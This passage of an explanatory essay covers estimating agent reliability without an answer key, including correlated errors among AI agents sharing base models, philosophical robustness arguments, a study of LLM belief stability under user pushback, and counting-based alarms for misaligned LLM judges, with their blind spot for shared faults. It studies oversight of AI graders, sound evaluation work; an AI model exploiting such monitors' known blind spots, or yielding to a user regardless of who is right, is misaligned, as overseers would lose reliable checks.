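Shared error also distorts estimates of which agents are reliable. Suppose two agents always give the same answers and are right 60% of the time, while a third works independently and is right 90% of the time. The first two agree on every question, and each agrees with the third on 58%. The three-agent formula, which assumes independence, then gives the first two an accuracy of 100% and the third an accuracy of 58%. If we trust these figures and follow the first two, we will be right 60% of the time instead of 90%.

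Much less copying is enough to cause problems. In the next table, the second agent copies some of its answers from the first and answers the rest independently. Each agent is still right 60% of the time.

| Share of answers copied | Estimate for each of the first two | Estimate for the third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| One in eight | 70% | 70% |
| Half | 86% | 61% |
| All | 100% | 58% |

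If the second agent copies one answer in eight, the best agent appears no better than the others, and any more copying makes it appear the worst. Without copying, the two weak agents agree on only 52% of questions, so even a little copying greatly increases their agreement beyond chance, which the formula uses to estimate skill.

### Thirteen AI agents on five base models

Berti-Equille studied this problem with 13 AI agents that ran on only five base models. Six used Llama 3.2 with different instructions or methods, such as acting as a sceptic or taking the most common answer from five attempts. Four used versions of Qwen 2.5, and the other three each used a different model. The main test was 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The Llama agents were the largest group and the least accurate. They answered 43% to 49% of the questions correctly, compared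 with 76% to 83% for the Qwen agents and 61% to 63% for the other three.

Berti-Equille's method reduces the weight of related agents so that each group counts as about one vote:

1. Put the agents into groups, either by their base model or by how often they give the same answers.
2. Divide one vote equally among the members of each group, so that each Llama agent gets a sixth of a vote and each Qwen agent a quarter.
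3. Use these weights to estimate the answers, then estimate each agent's reliability from how well it matches them.
4. Repeat the third step, giving more influence to agents with higher estimated reliability.

This method was right on 71.6% of the questions, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary majority vote, and both ways of forming the groups did equally well. On 10,000 MMLU questions, grouping by base model gave a smaller gain, from 67.4% to 70.7%. Almost all of the improvement came from the weights, since a single weighted vote without repetition was right on 71.7% of the original questions.

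The Dawid-Skene method, which assumes independence, answered only 50.0% of the questions correctly. Its answers matched the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8% of the questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. The reliability estimates differed even more. On a scale from −1 for a fully reversed ranking to +1 for a perfect one, Dawid-Skene scored −0.62, and Berti-Equille's method, using groups based on agreement, scored +0.94. On the larger set of questions, Berti-Equille's method scored +0.68.

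These gains depend on the largest group being weak. Berti-Equille repeated the comparison with hundreds of smaller selections of the same agents. On MMLU, when the largest group was not the most accurate, weighting by base model beat majority voting in 98% of the random selections, typically by about 10 percentage points. When the largest group was the most accurate, weighting lost in 84% of them, typically by about 3 points. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full set raised majority voting's accuracy from 61% to 81%, since the copies were usually right. The weighted method stayed at about 71% because it counted the copies as one group.

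The agents used fairly small models run on local computers, so the size of these gains may not carry over to the strongest current models. The reversal would probably still occur, because any method that gives a group less influence loses accuracy when the group is right and everyone else is wrong.

### Finding copies by their mistakes

Teachers sometimes use shared mistakes to catch cheating. Two pupils who give the same correct answers may both have studied, but two who give the same strange wrong answers have probably copied. Berti-Equille and two co-authors applied this idea to websites in 2009, and it also seems a natural way to identify related AI agents.

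Without an answer key, however, the argument is circular. We need to know which answers are wrong to detect copying from shared mistakes, but we need to know who is copying to decide which answers are wrong. In the example with two copies and one better, independent agent, the copies always win the vote. If we take the winning answers as correct, the copies appear to make no mistakes, so we find no shared ones, and the independent agent appears to be wrong on 42% of the questions.

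Berti-Equille tested this by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to school science questions. Once there were enough of them to win the vote, looking for shared mistakes was only about 46% accurate. Grouping the agents by base model was about 86% accurate when the false agents were known to share one. When their origin was hidden, grouping agents by how often they agreed was about 72% accurate.

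Grouping agents by agreement avoids the circularity because it doesn't require knowing who is right. But good agents also agree with one another, so the method can group them as if they had copied each other. On the simulated independent agents mentioned earlier, it was right on 98.3% of questions, about one percentage point below the Dawid-Skene method.

### What a few known answers add

Berti-Equille tested whether two measures that need no answer key could predict when using weights to reduce a group's influence would help. The first was how often the largest group's most common answer matched that of the other agents, and the second was how often weighting changed the result of the majority vote. Across 2,852 selections of agents on four sets of questions, neither measure did much better than chance at separating the cases where weighting helped from those where it hurt.

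Other measures may do better, but none can work in every case. Suppose that four agents answer yes-or-no questions, and that the first two always agree. All four agree on 49% of the questions, the two pairs take opposite sides on 33%, and exactly one of the last two sides with the first pair on 18%. At least two explanations fit these answers perfectly:

| | First two agents | Last two agents |
|---|---|---|
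| First explanation | Copies, right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 90% of the time |
| Second explanation | Always right | Each right 58% of the time, and often wrong together |

Asking more questions of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations, since both predict exactly the same pattern of answers. Knowing where the agents came from or having them answer from different evidence might help. But the quickest solution is to look up the answer to one question on which the pairs take opposite sides. The first pair would be right on such a question 2% of the time under the first explanation and 100% of the time under the second.

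A few known answers were very useful in Berti-Equille's study. Choosing the agent that did best on 20 labelled MMLU questions gave 80.5% accuracy on the others, compared with 71.1% for the weighted method without labels. Five labels were enough to do better than weighting. A short test could separate the agents because their accuracy differed so much. An agent that is right 80% of the time should get about 16 of 20 questions right, and one that is right 45% of the time should get about nine. Using the labels to adjust the weighted method was much less effective. With ten labels, the adjusted method got 66.9% of the questions right, compared with 71.3% when it used an automatic setting that needed no labels.

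## Stability of an evaluation across different evidence

A rib that hides a tumour on an X-ray may not hide it on an ultrasound scan, and it has no effect on a blood test. A doctor who would reach the same diagnosis from each test alone is therefore less likely to have made a mistake specific to X-rays.

*Stability* is how little an evaluation changes when the evaluator receives different evidence. A simple way to measure it is to ask the evaluator for a separate evaluation based on each source and compare the highest with the lowest. If a doctor puts the probability of a tumour at 78% from the X-ray, 80% from the scan and 83% from the blood test, the spread is 5 percentage points. Anyone can calculate this without knowing whether the patient has a tumour.

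Agreement compares the evaluations of several agents, while stability compares one agent's evaluations across different evidence. Two doctors can agree about an X-ray and then both change their minds when they see the scan. Repeating an answer on the same evidence doesn't establish stability either. One of the anaesthetists in the 1979 dataset graded every form three times, but the forms stayed the same, so even identical grades could not show whether examining the patient would have changed the anaesthetist's judgment.

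Stability is also different from high confidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a 50% probability on the next toss, even after watching a hundred others. A juror who is 95% sure of a defendant's guilt because of one witness may drop to 30% after learning that the witness was abroad that day.

### The argument from robustness

Philosophers of science usually discuss this subject under the name *robustness*. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, defines it as support for a hypothesis from several techniques with independent background assumptions. The argument for trusting a robust judgement has four steps:

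1. The judgement stays the same when the evidence and the method change.
2. If a feature peculiar to one source had produced the judgement, the judgement would probably have changed when another source took its place.
3. So the features peculiar to any one source probably did not produce it.
4. Something that the sources have in common did, and the most likely candidate is the truth of the judgement.

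The third step follows from the first two. The fourth is weaker, because the sources may also have a flaw in common.

The same reasoning applies to theoretical models. According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, the philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that robustness identifies the assumptions that "drive" a result. For example, a well-known predator-prey model implies that a poison killing the same proportion of both will leave more prey and fewer predators. The first derivation assumed that prey cannot hide. Later modellers let the prey hide and got the same result, so it does not depend on that assumption. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen argues that this should make modellers more confident that the result depends on the remaining assumptions, such as that predators thrive on prey and prey suffer from predators.

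McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that this kind of argument treats a logical truth as if it were new evidence. Whether a result follows from a model is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would have known it all along. Lehtinen replies that real modellers are not perfect reasoners and learn something when they complete a derivation. But Lehtinen accepts that they learn about the model, so evidence about real predators and prey has to come from somewhere else.

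Measurements can supply such evidence, and the standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance (about 6 × 10²³). In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin used the consistent values that very different methods gave for this number to argue that molecules exist. The methods Stegenga lists include the jiggling of small particles in a fluid, radioactive decay, X-ray scattering, the radiation from hot objects and electrochemistry. An error in the theory of jiggling particles would have distorted the first estimate, but there is no obvious reason for it to distort the electrochemical estimate by the same amount. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that the match would be miraculous if matter were not made of atoms and molecules. As with a crime that has a hundred suspects, there were many possible wrong answers, so a chance match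 was very unlikely.

### Combining opinions based on separate evidence

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two agents each examine some evidence and reach a probability of 0.80. Each agent's evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 4. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) bases its account of an ideal robustness argument on the rule that the likelihood ratios of conditionally independent evidence multiply. If the two agents' evidence is conditionally independent, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, which supports a probability of 0.94. If both agents read the same report, the second reading adds nothing, and the probability stays at 0.80.

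Many real cases fall between these two. When agents have some evidence in common and the rest is conditionally independent, the following formula avoids counting the common part twice:

pooled odds = (first agent's odds × second agent's odds) / odds on the common evidence alone

| What the agents have in common | Odds on the common evidence | Pooled odds | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the even starting odds | 1:1 | 16:1 | 0.94 |
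| One clue with a likelihood ratio of 2 | 2:1 | 8:1 | 0.89 |
| All their evidence | 4:1 | 4:1 | 0.80 |

When two agents with separate evidence both assign a claim 80% probability, the pooled probability depends heavily on where the claim started. If it started at 20%, the pooled probability is 98%. If it started at 90%, the pooled probability is only 64%, because both agents found evidence against the claim.

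When an agent reaches the same probability from different evidence, that stability supports the direction of the judgement but not the figure itself. An agent who arrives at 80% from one body of evidence and again at 80% from another has given stable evaluations, but should not give 80% after seeing both.

### When repeated evidence is stronger

The *variety-of-evidence thesis* holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than repeated evidence of the same kind. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002).

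In one example, a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and predicts an effect that occurs 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument for detecting the effect has a 20% chance of working perfectly. Otherwise, it gives a positive reading at random 20% of the time. Two positive readings from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, while one positive reading from each of two instruments raises it only to 77%.

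A broken instrument seldom gives two positive readings in a row, so two positive readings from the same instrument raise the probability that it works from 20% to 76%. One positive reading from each of two instruments raises that probability to only 46% for each. The second instrument adds independence, but here the trust gained from repetition matters more. Bovens and Hartmann prove that one instrument is better whenever the probability that an instrument is broken and would give a negative reading exceeds 50%. In this example, that probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

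This result depends on broken instruments giving a fresh random reading each time. A faulty bathroom scale is more likely to make the same error every morning. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, showed that the thesis holds if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead. Suppose a broken instrument always gives the same reading, with a 20% chance that this reading is positive. A second reading from the same instrument then adds no information, and the probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.65 after the first. Positive readings from two different instruments still raise it to 0.77.

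But bias does not remove all the exceptions. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that testing the same prediction twice can be better than testing two different predictions, even with fairly reliable sources. One set of their figures fits an imaginary medical case in which a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each of two proteins appears in the blood of 33% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. One laboratory tests for both. There is a 75% chance that it is reliable, an 8% chance that it calls every sample positive and a 17% chance that it calls every sample negative.

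A positive result for the first protein raises the probability of disease to 79%. A positive result for the second protein then lowers it to 67%, whereas repeating the first test would have left it at 79%. Only about 11% of people with the disease have both proteins, so a laboratory that calls everything positive becomes the more likely explanation for the two results. The probability that the laboratory does this rises from 8% to 39% after the first result and to 67% after the second.

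Testing a second prediction is worse for 28% of the possible values in Claveau and Grenier's model when one source does both tests, and for 18% when two independent sources do them. These shares don't measure how often the problem arises in practice, since real cases need not be spread evenly over the possible values. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

A bias can also be partial, as when a medical study's sponsor makes a positive result more likely without guaranteeing it. Osimani and Landes model this case in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. In their model, the choice between repeating a study and running a different one depends only on whether a positive result is stronger evidence from a sponsored study or an unsponsored one. Suppose that unsponsored studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and report an effect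 5% of the time when there is none, which is a likelihood ratio of 16. If the rates for sponsored studies are 95% and 20%, the ratio is only 4.75, and a different study is the better choice however likely it is that the first had a sponsor. Repeating the study is better only if sponsored studies provide the stronger evidence, which seems unusual. Varied evidence is therefore a sensible default when a faulty source would tend to repeat its mistakes.

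### Conflicting results and common flaws

Stegenga's main objection to robustness is that different kinds of evidence rarely support the same conclusion. In 2009, for instance, experts disagreed about how influenza spreads. Clinicians thought it required close contact, because outbreaks seldom spread over long distances and hospital staff rarely caught it without giving close care. Other scientists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, experiments on prisoners in the 1960s and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence created the problem.

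*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies, with examples from clinical research, that robustness still has a role as an aim of inquiry. People can also combine conflicting evidence if they know the likelihood ratios. For example, if one result multiplies the odds by 4 and another halves them, together they double the odds. Stegenga's point is harder to answer when nobody can say what ratio to give an outbreak on an aeroplane or a doctor's years of experience. Even then, the conflict is a useful warning, because someone who had seen only one kind of evidence would have been too confident.

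A more serious danger is a flaw that affects every method. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with light and electron microscopes after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and other researchers purified it and studied its function. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created it. Stegenga and Menon describe the shared preparation technique as a bottleneck through which all the evidence passed. They use Wimsatt's word *pseudorobustness* for support that looks more varied than it is.

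A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it depends on a single source. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that passes traits between bacteria. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% protein. The objection was fair, since a trace of protein could have distorted the results of several tests at once, but the conclusion was right.

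Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, argues that using diverse methods to reach the same result has no advantage. In one example, ten witnesses see a car from different angles and report the same licence number, but the driver has a device that displays a false number, and seeing the car from different angles does not reveal this.

Hudson also argues that conditional independence is too easy to achieve, because a second run of an experiment with a trivial change counts as independent of the first, given the truth of the claim. Trivial repetition could then raise the probability of the claim almost as far as one likes. This argument is less convincing. A fault in the equipment would probably affect both runs, so their results are not conditionally independent. Diverse methods can't guarantee independence either, but they make it more plausible.

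Hudson suggests instead using different methods to discover different properties and checking whether the properties fit together. People in the sixteenth century had several separate reasons to believe that the sun goes round the earth, but Galileo's observations of Venus and of Jupiter's moons did not fit that belief. This approach is good for exposing errors, but it does not always make a hypothesis more probable. In the laboratory example, the second property lowered the probability of disease.

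### Evidence that matters only when pooled

Even when pieces of evidence share no flaw, each can support a claim while together they count against it. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood.

| | Suspects from La Jolla | Other suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
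| Both | 20% | 40% |

A detective who considers only the hair gives a 60% probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla, and a detective who considers only the blood gives the same figure. Although the judgement seems stable across the two kinds of evidence, the correct probability given both is 33%, because suspects with both features are twice as common outside La Jolla. Multiplying the likelihood ratios would wrongly give 69%. Conditional independence would rule out this discrepancy, but Stegenga and Menon point out that scientists are often in no position to know whether it holds.

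The most extreme case needs only two fair coins. Ann sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and the claim is that the coins match. They match in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so the claim starts with a probability of 0.5. If Ann sees heads, Bob's coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so her probability stays at 0.5. The same is true if she sees tails, and Bob is in the same position. Whatever they see, Ann and Bob agree exactly and neither changes their opinion, even though their pooled evidence shows whether the coins match.

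Ann and Bob have each seen one coin, so 0.5 is the right probability for each of them to give the claim that the coins match. The formula for pooled odds also gives 0.5, because each coin has a likelihood ratio of 1. The formula fails here because the coins are not conditionally independent. If we know that they match, we can infer Bob's coin from Ann's. Ann and Bob could settle the claim by telling each other what they saw, but they would learn nothing from exchanging probabilities.

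This is called the parity case because the coins match when the number of heads is even, and parity is the mathematical term for whether a number is even or odd. With ten coins, someone who has seen any nine still gives a probability of 0.5 that the number of heads is even, until they see the tenth. An evaluation can therefore stay the same for every partial selection of the evidence and still change when all of it is seen.

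Few real claims are this extreme, but a milder version of the problem can arise whenever a claim depends on how two facts combine. Stegenga and Menon imagine two drugs that each help a patient survive but together form a lethal toxin. If a patient has taken both, a nurse who knows about only one drug and a colleague who knows about only the other each have good reason to be optimistic, even though the patient is in danger.

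### Stability that comes from ignoring evidence

A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives perfectly stable readings, and an anaesthetist who puts every patient in grade 2 gives equally stable grades. Both score better on stability than a careful evaluator whose judgement changes a little with each new fact.

An evaluator can be stable because it ignores important evidence. People can often detect this without an answer key, because they can know that a change in the evidence should matter without knowing the right answer. For example, retyping a patient's form in another font should not affect an anaesthetist's grade, but adding a serious heart condition should make it worse. An anaesthetist who gives the same grade to all three versions of the form is ignoring something important, whatever the correct grade is. A high stability score is therefore more convincing if the evaluator has also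 responded to changes that should matter.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured a related kind of stability in 12 AI models released in 2024 and early 2025. Their paper, from September 2026, starts from a philosophical theory on which a belief is stable if it remains probable enough whatever else the believer considers possible. For example, a model may be equally sure of the countries in which Paris and Oslo lie. But if it also thinks that Oslo could be a Swedish city, its belief about Oslo is less secure. They define the stability of a belief as

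number of other statements that leave the belief's probability above a threshold / number of other statements

A belief's stability is measured against all the other statements on the same subject that the model does not reject. To estimate the probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's internal activity as it processed sentences of the form "Given this, that". A typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A belief's probability with no other statement given accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, so stability measures something other than confidence. But the scores changed a good deal when they estimated the probabilities another way, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the figures.

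They then tested whether the less stable beliefs were easier to change. They paired statements that a model considered about equally probable but that differed in stability. The model judged each statement true or false, and then a user disagreed with it three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the model's first answer moved more, up or down, for the less stable statements. The effect was small, typically between one and three percentage points, and the margin of error included zero in 24 of the 36.

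The experiment tests whether beliefs persist under challenge, not whether they are true. The challenges imitated a user who disagreed, and giving way to such a user may be a weakness or a sensible correction, depending on who is right. The same statements tended to be unusually stable across different models, but Dies and colleagues caution that this could come from the statements or from the method of measurement. They add that a wrong belief that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable but unreliable.

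## How much error a disagreement proves

If one doctor says that a patient has a tumour and another says that the patient doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. Counting such disagreements therefore gives a minimum number of mistakes, even without an answer key. The true number may be higher, because two doctors who agree may both be wrong.

### The minimum error

Suppose that two doctors read the same 100 X-rays and give different answers on 30 of them. At least one doctor is wrong on each of those 30, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them. One of them may have made all 30, or they may have made 15 each, but they can't both have made fewer than 15. In general, if two agents differ on a share d of questions and have error rates e₁ and e₂, then

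e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

The worse agent is therefore wrong on at least d/2 of the questions. If both agents are supposed to be at least 90% accurate, their error rates can add up to at most 20%, so a disagreement rate above 20% proves that at least one of them is less than 90% accurate.

Unlike the formula that calculates accuracies from agreement rates, this bound doesn't assume that errors are independent or that most agents beat chance. It only requires each question to have one right answer. For yes-or-no questions, we can also say exactly what it leaves out. If w is the share of questions on which both agents are wrong, then

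e₁ + e₂ = d + 2w

The agents' answers show d but not w, because questions both agents get wrong look the same as questions both get right.

A little outside information makes the bound more useful. If someone discovers that the first doctor was wrong on 5 of the 100 X-rays, the second must have been wrong on 25 to 35. Disagreement also proves more when there are many possible answers. If five witnesses name five different culprits for a crime that one person committed, at least four of them are wrong.

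### Alarms that need no answer key

A company that uses AI models to grade other models' work has to decide how to check the graders, since any additional graders would need checking too. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, proposes an alarm that relies only on counting. The user chooses a required accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would allow all the graders to meet it.

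*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives an earlier version, which requires graders to be right on more than half of the good items and more than half of the bad ones. Suppose one grader passes 80 of 100 items and another passes 20. The first fails only 20 items, so it can fail more than half of the bad ones only if fewer than 40 are bad, which means more than 60 are good. The second passes only 20, so it can pass more than half of the good ones only if fewer than 40 are good. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one grader does not meet the requirement.

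The alarm checks every possible number of good items this way. With two graders and 100 items, it goes off whenever one grader passes at least 50 more items than the other.

The documentation for NTQR, a software package that does these calculations, includes an example called *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*. In it, three older AI models judged whether another model's solutions to 281 arithmetic problems contained a mistake. The example includes the true answers, so we can compare the bound with the judges' actual error rates.

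| Pair of judges | Share of solutions they disagreed on | Minimum error rate of the worse judge | Actual error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro and GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 39% | 79% and 17% |
| Mistral and GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 37% | 75% and 17% |
| Gemini Pro and Mistral | 18% | 9% | 79% and 75% |

The first two pairs would set off an alarm that required 90% accuracy. The third pair, Gemini Pro and Mistral, would not, although both judges were wrong on at least three quarters of the solutions. Of the 281 solutions, 237 contained mistakes, but each judge reported mistakes in only 27. They gave the same answer on 231 solutions and were both wrong on 192 of those.

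The alarm also can't identify the judge at fault. GPT-4-Turbo was by far the most accurate of the three, but someone who saw only the answers might blame it, because the other two usually agreed against it. Even GPT-4-Turbo was not a good judge, because it recognised fewer than half of the correct solutions. Both judges in each of the first two pairs failed the more-than-half requirement, but the alarm could prove only that at least one in each pair did.

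Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends the method to three possible answers. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each compared the same 25 pairs of chatbot replies and decided whether reply A was better, reply B was better or the two were tied. The panel chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these totals set off the alarm for any required accuracy above 46%.

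That figure appears to be a mistake. Suppose that the right answers were A for 6 pairs, B for 15 and a tie for 4. The panel could then have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of these, respectively, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3. Both would have been right at least two thirds of the time on every kind of answer, so only a requirement above two thirds should set off the alarm. An alarm set at 50% should therefore not have gone off, even though GPT-4 was failing on ties. It recognised only one of seven, measured against the majority view of human experts.

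Totals can also hide disagreements. Two graders who each pass 50 of 100 items have identical totals even if they never pass the same item. Comparing their answers item by item shows that they disagree on all 100, so at least one of them must be wrong on 50 or more. But no comparison can detect a fault that all the graders share. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend using enough graders that they are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

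Formulas that assume independent errors can give impossible results, like the 107% accuracy mentioned earlier. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) treats such results as another alarm. In the arithmetic example, one of these formulas estimated that Mistral was 103.6% accurate on correct solutions. This is a useful warning about the estimate, but even unconnected agents' errors can be slightly correlated by chance.

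### How much disagreement to expect

Good agents make different mistakes, so some disagreement is normal. Independent agents who are right 90% and 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree on 74% of them, as we saw earlier, so they should disagree on 26%. If their errors aren't independent, agents with the same accuracies could disagree on as few as 10% of the questions, if the better agent is wrong only when the other is too, or as many as 30%, if they are never wrong together. A rate well below 26% suggests that they share errors. A rate well above it suggests that at least one of them is less accurate than we thought, or that they tend to make mistakes on different questions.

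How far the expected rate lies from the bound depends on how accurate the agents are.

| Accuracy of each agent | Expected disagreement if errors are independent | Disagreement that proves one falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | Above 2% |
| 95% | 9.5% | Above 10% |
| 90% | 18% | Above 20% |
| 80% | 32% | Above 40% |
| 60% | 48% | Above 80% |

For very accurate agents, the bound is only slightly above the expected rate of disagreement, so even a small excess proves that something is wrong. For agents who are right 60% of the time, disagreement would have to rise from 48% to more than 80% before it proved anything. Similarly, in the case of the conflicting witnesses, a conflict barely lowered trust in people who were probably guessing.

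Chance also affects how often two agents disagree. Two independent agents who are each 90% accurate in the long run will differ on more than 20 of 100 questions about a quarter of the time. The bound still holds, since at least one of them must have got more than 10 questions wrong, but that agent may just have scored below its long-run accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the same two agents would differ on more than 200 only about 5% of the time.

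### Measurements with stated errors

Two instruments rarely give the same reading, so we compare the gap with the errors their makers or users expect. Suppose three instruments measure the same rod as 10.0, 10.5 and 10.2 centimetres, each with a stated error of plus or minus 0.1. The stated error is a standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. The first two readings are 0.5 apart, so at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more, just as two doctors who differ on 30 X-rays can't both have made fewer than 15 mistakes.

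The *Birge ratio*, named after the physicist Raymond Birge, compares the scatter of a whole set of readings with their stated errors:

Birge ratio = √(sum of (distance from the average / stated error)² / (number of readings − 1))

The average of the three readings is 10.23. Their distances from it, divided by the stated error of 0.1, are 2.33, 2.67 and 0.33. The squares of these add up to 12.67. Half of that is 6.33, and the square root of 6.33 is about 2.5. When the stated errors differ, the average gives more weight to readings with smaller errors.

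If the stated errors are right and independent, the ratio should be close to 1. If errors also follow a bell curve, three readings would produce a ratio of 2.5 or more by luck only about once in 560 times. Smaller excesses are harder to interpret when there are few readings. The chance of getting a ratio of at least 1.5 by luck is 11% with three readings, but only 0.4% with 16.

A common remedy is to multiply every stated error by the ratio, which would turn plus or minus 0.1 into plus or minus 0.25. This makes the readings consistent with one another but doesn't identify the faulty instrument. Like the alarms, the ratio can miss a shared fault. Readings of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 have a ratio of exactly 1, even if the rod is 11 centimetres long.

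### The gravitational constant

Physicists have had this problem for decades with the gravitational constant, G, which determines how strongly any two masses attract each other. The attraction between laboratory-sized objects is tiny, and experimenters often measure it by how far it twists a thin fibre. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 measurements of G. The highest was only about 0.06% above the lowest, but most of the stated errors were much smaller than that, and the Birge ratio was 3.6.

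Even a single team's results can conflict. In 2018, one team reported two values for the gravitational constant, each measured by a different method: 6.674184 and 6.674484 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), each with a stated error of 0.000078. The values differ by 0.0003, so at least one of them is off by 0.00015 or more, nearly twice its stated error.

Merkatas and colleagues argue that either the experiments measured different quantities or the stated errors leave something out. They use the term *dark uncertainty* for errors that show up only when people compare independent results. Dai (2021), in *variance of Newtonian constant from local gravitational acceleration measurements*, found far too little variation in 22 years of gravity records for changes in G itself to explain the scatter. Ordinary mistakes are a more likely explanation. Merkatas and colleagues describe one team that applied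 the same correction twice, another that miscalculated two effects, and a third that forgot the gravity of the air that its heavy masses displaced. All three later corrected their results, but the 16 measurements still conflict.

In *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), the committee that recommends official values multiplies all 16 stated errors by 3.9 so that every result falls within two enlarged errors of the recommended value. The most extreme result, from a French experiment, was 7.75 stated errors away. Merkatas and colleagues object that enlarging every error by the same factor penalises results near the consensus too heavily, and propose adding different amounts of uncertainty to different results. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, found that leaving out the French experiment lowers the Birge ratio only from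 3.61 to 3.07, so that experiment explains only part of the disagreement.

Physicists at NIST, the US standards institute, spent ten years repeating the French experiment. To keep the team from steering towards an expected answer, a colleague altered some of the recorded masses by an amount kept secret until the analysis was finished. The result, published in April 2026, was 0.0235% lower than the French one, even though the two experiments used nearly the same design. At least one of them must therefore be off by at least half that difference, or about 0.012%. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* notes that the new value is closer to the official one, but that doesn't show which experiment is wrong, because the official value is an average of conflicting results.

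The pattern of a disagreement can sometimes suggest its cause. The NIST team measured the twisting force in two ways, by letting the apparatus turn and by holding it still with an electric voltage. Kumar points out that the first method gave a higher figure in all four matched comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.1 trillionths of a newton-metre. The difference was about the same for copper and sapphire masses, although the force was more than twice as large with copper. A calibration error proportional to the force should have produced a much smaller difference with sapphire, so a fixed offset is a better explanation. Experimenters can look for such an offset, but the pattern does not show which method is right.

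### When the question may have several answers

G presumably has one true value, but it is less clear that one of two chatbot replies is always better. Human experts agree on about 80% of such comparisons in the collection that Corrada-Emmanuel used. If every comparison has a right answer, two experts who differ on 20% of them can't both be more than 90% accurate. If some comparisons are a matter of taste, the experts may not have made any mistakes on those. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the alarm proves only that no answer key would let all the graders meet the requirement, which could be because the test has no correct key.

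*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) raises the same problem. In the study, 29 teams used the same records of professional footballers to test whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for players with very light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference in that direction, and the other nine found no significant difference.

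The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The team with the highest estimate, 2.93, gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which includes every other team's estimate. The more serious conflict was between three teams whose intervals were 1.00 to 1.03, 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72. None of the three accounted for the same players and referees appearing many times in the data, so their intervals were probably much too narrow. But overlapping intervals are weaker evidence of agreement here than they would be for separate experiments, because the teams all had the same data and chance differences between samples can't explain why their estimates differed.

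Some of the difference may come from how the teams interpreted the question. It could mean whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards overall, or whether referees treat them differently from otherwise similar players. Defenders may get more red cards than strikers, so an analyst has reason to adjust for position only when answering the second question. Three teams adjusted only for the number of games, and others adjusted for up to seven additional factors. Two teams that answered different questions could both be right, and the bound on their errors would not apply.

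Teams that understood the question in the same way could still make different reasonable choices. The records listed each player's club when the data were collected, not when he received a red card. Adjusting for club might remove bias, or it might introduce errors because many players had changed clubs. If the question has one answer, two different estimates can't both be exactly right, though both teams may have chosen defensible methods and applied them carefully. The difference shows that the result is more uncertain than either team's confidence interval suggests, because each interval is calculated on the assumption that the team's method is correct.

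To separate these causes, the teams can agree on a precise question and then repeat each other's analyses. If the gap closes once they answer the same question, the wording caused the disagreement. If the gap remains, they can change one step at a time to find the choice responsible, and then ask whether that choice was a mistake or a matter of judgement.

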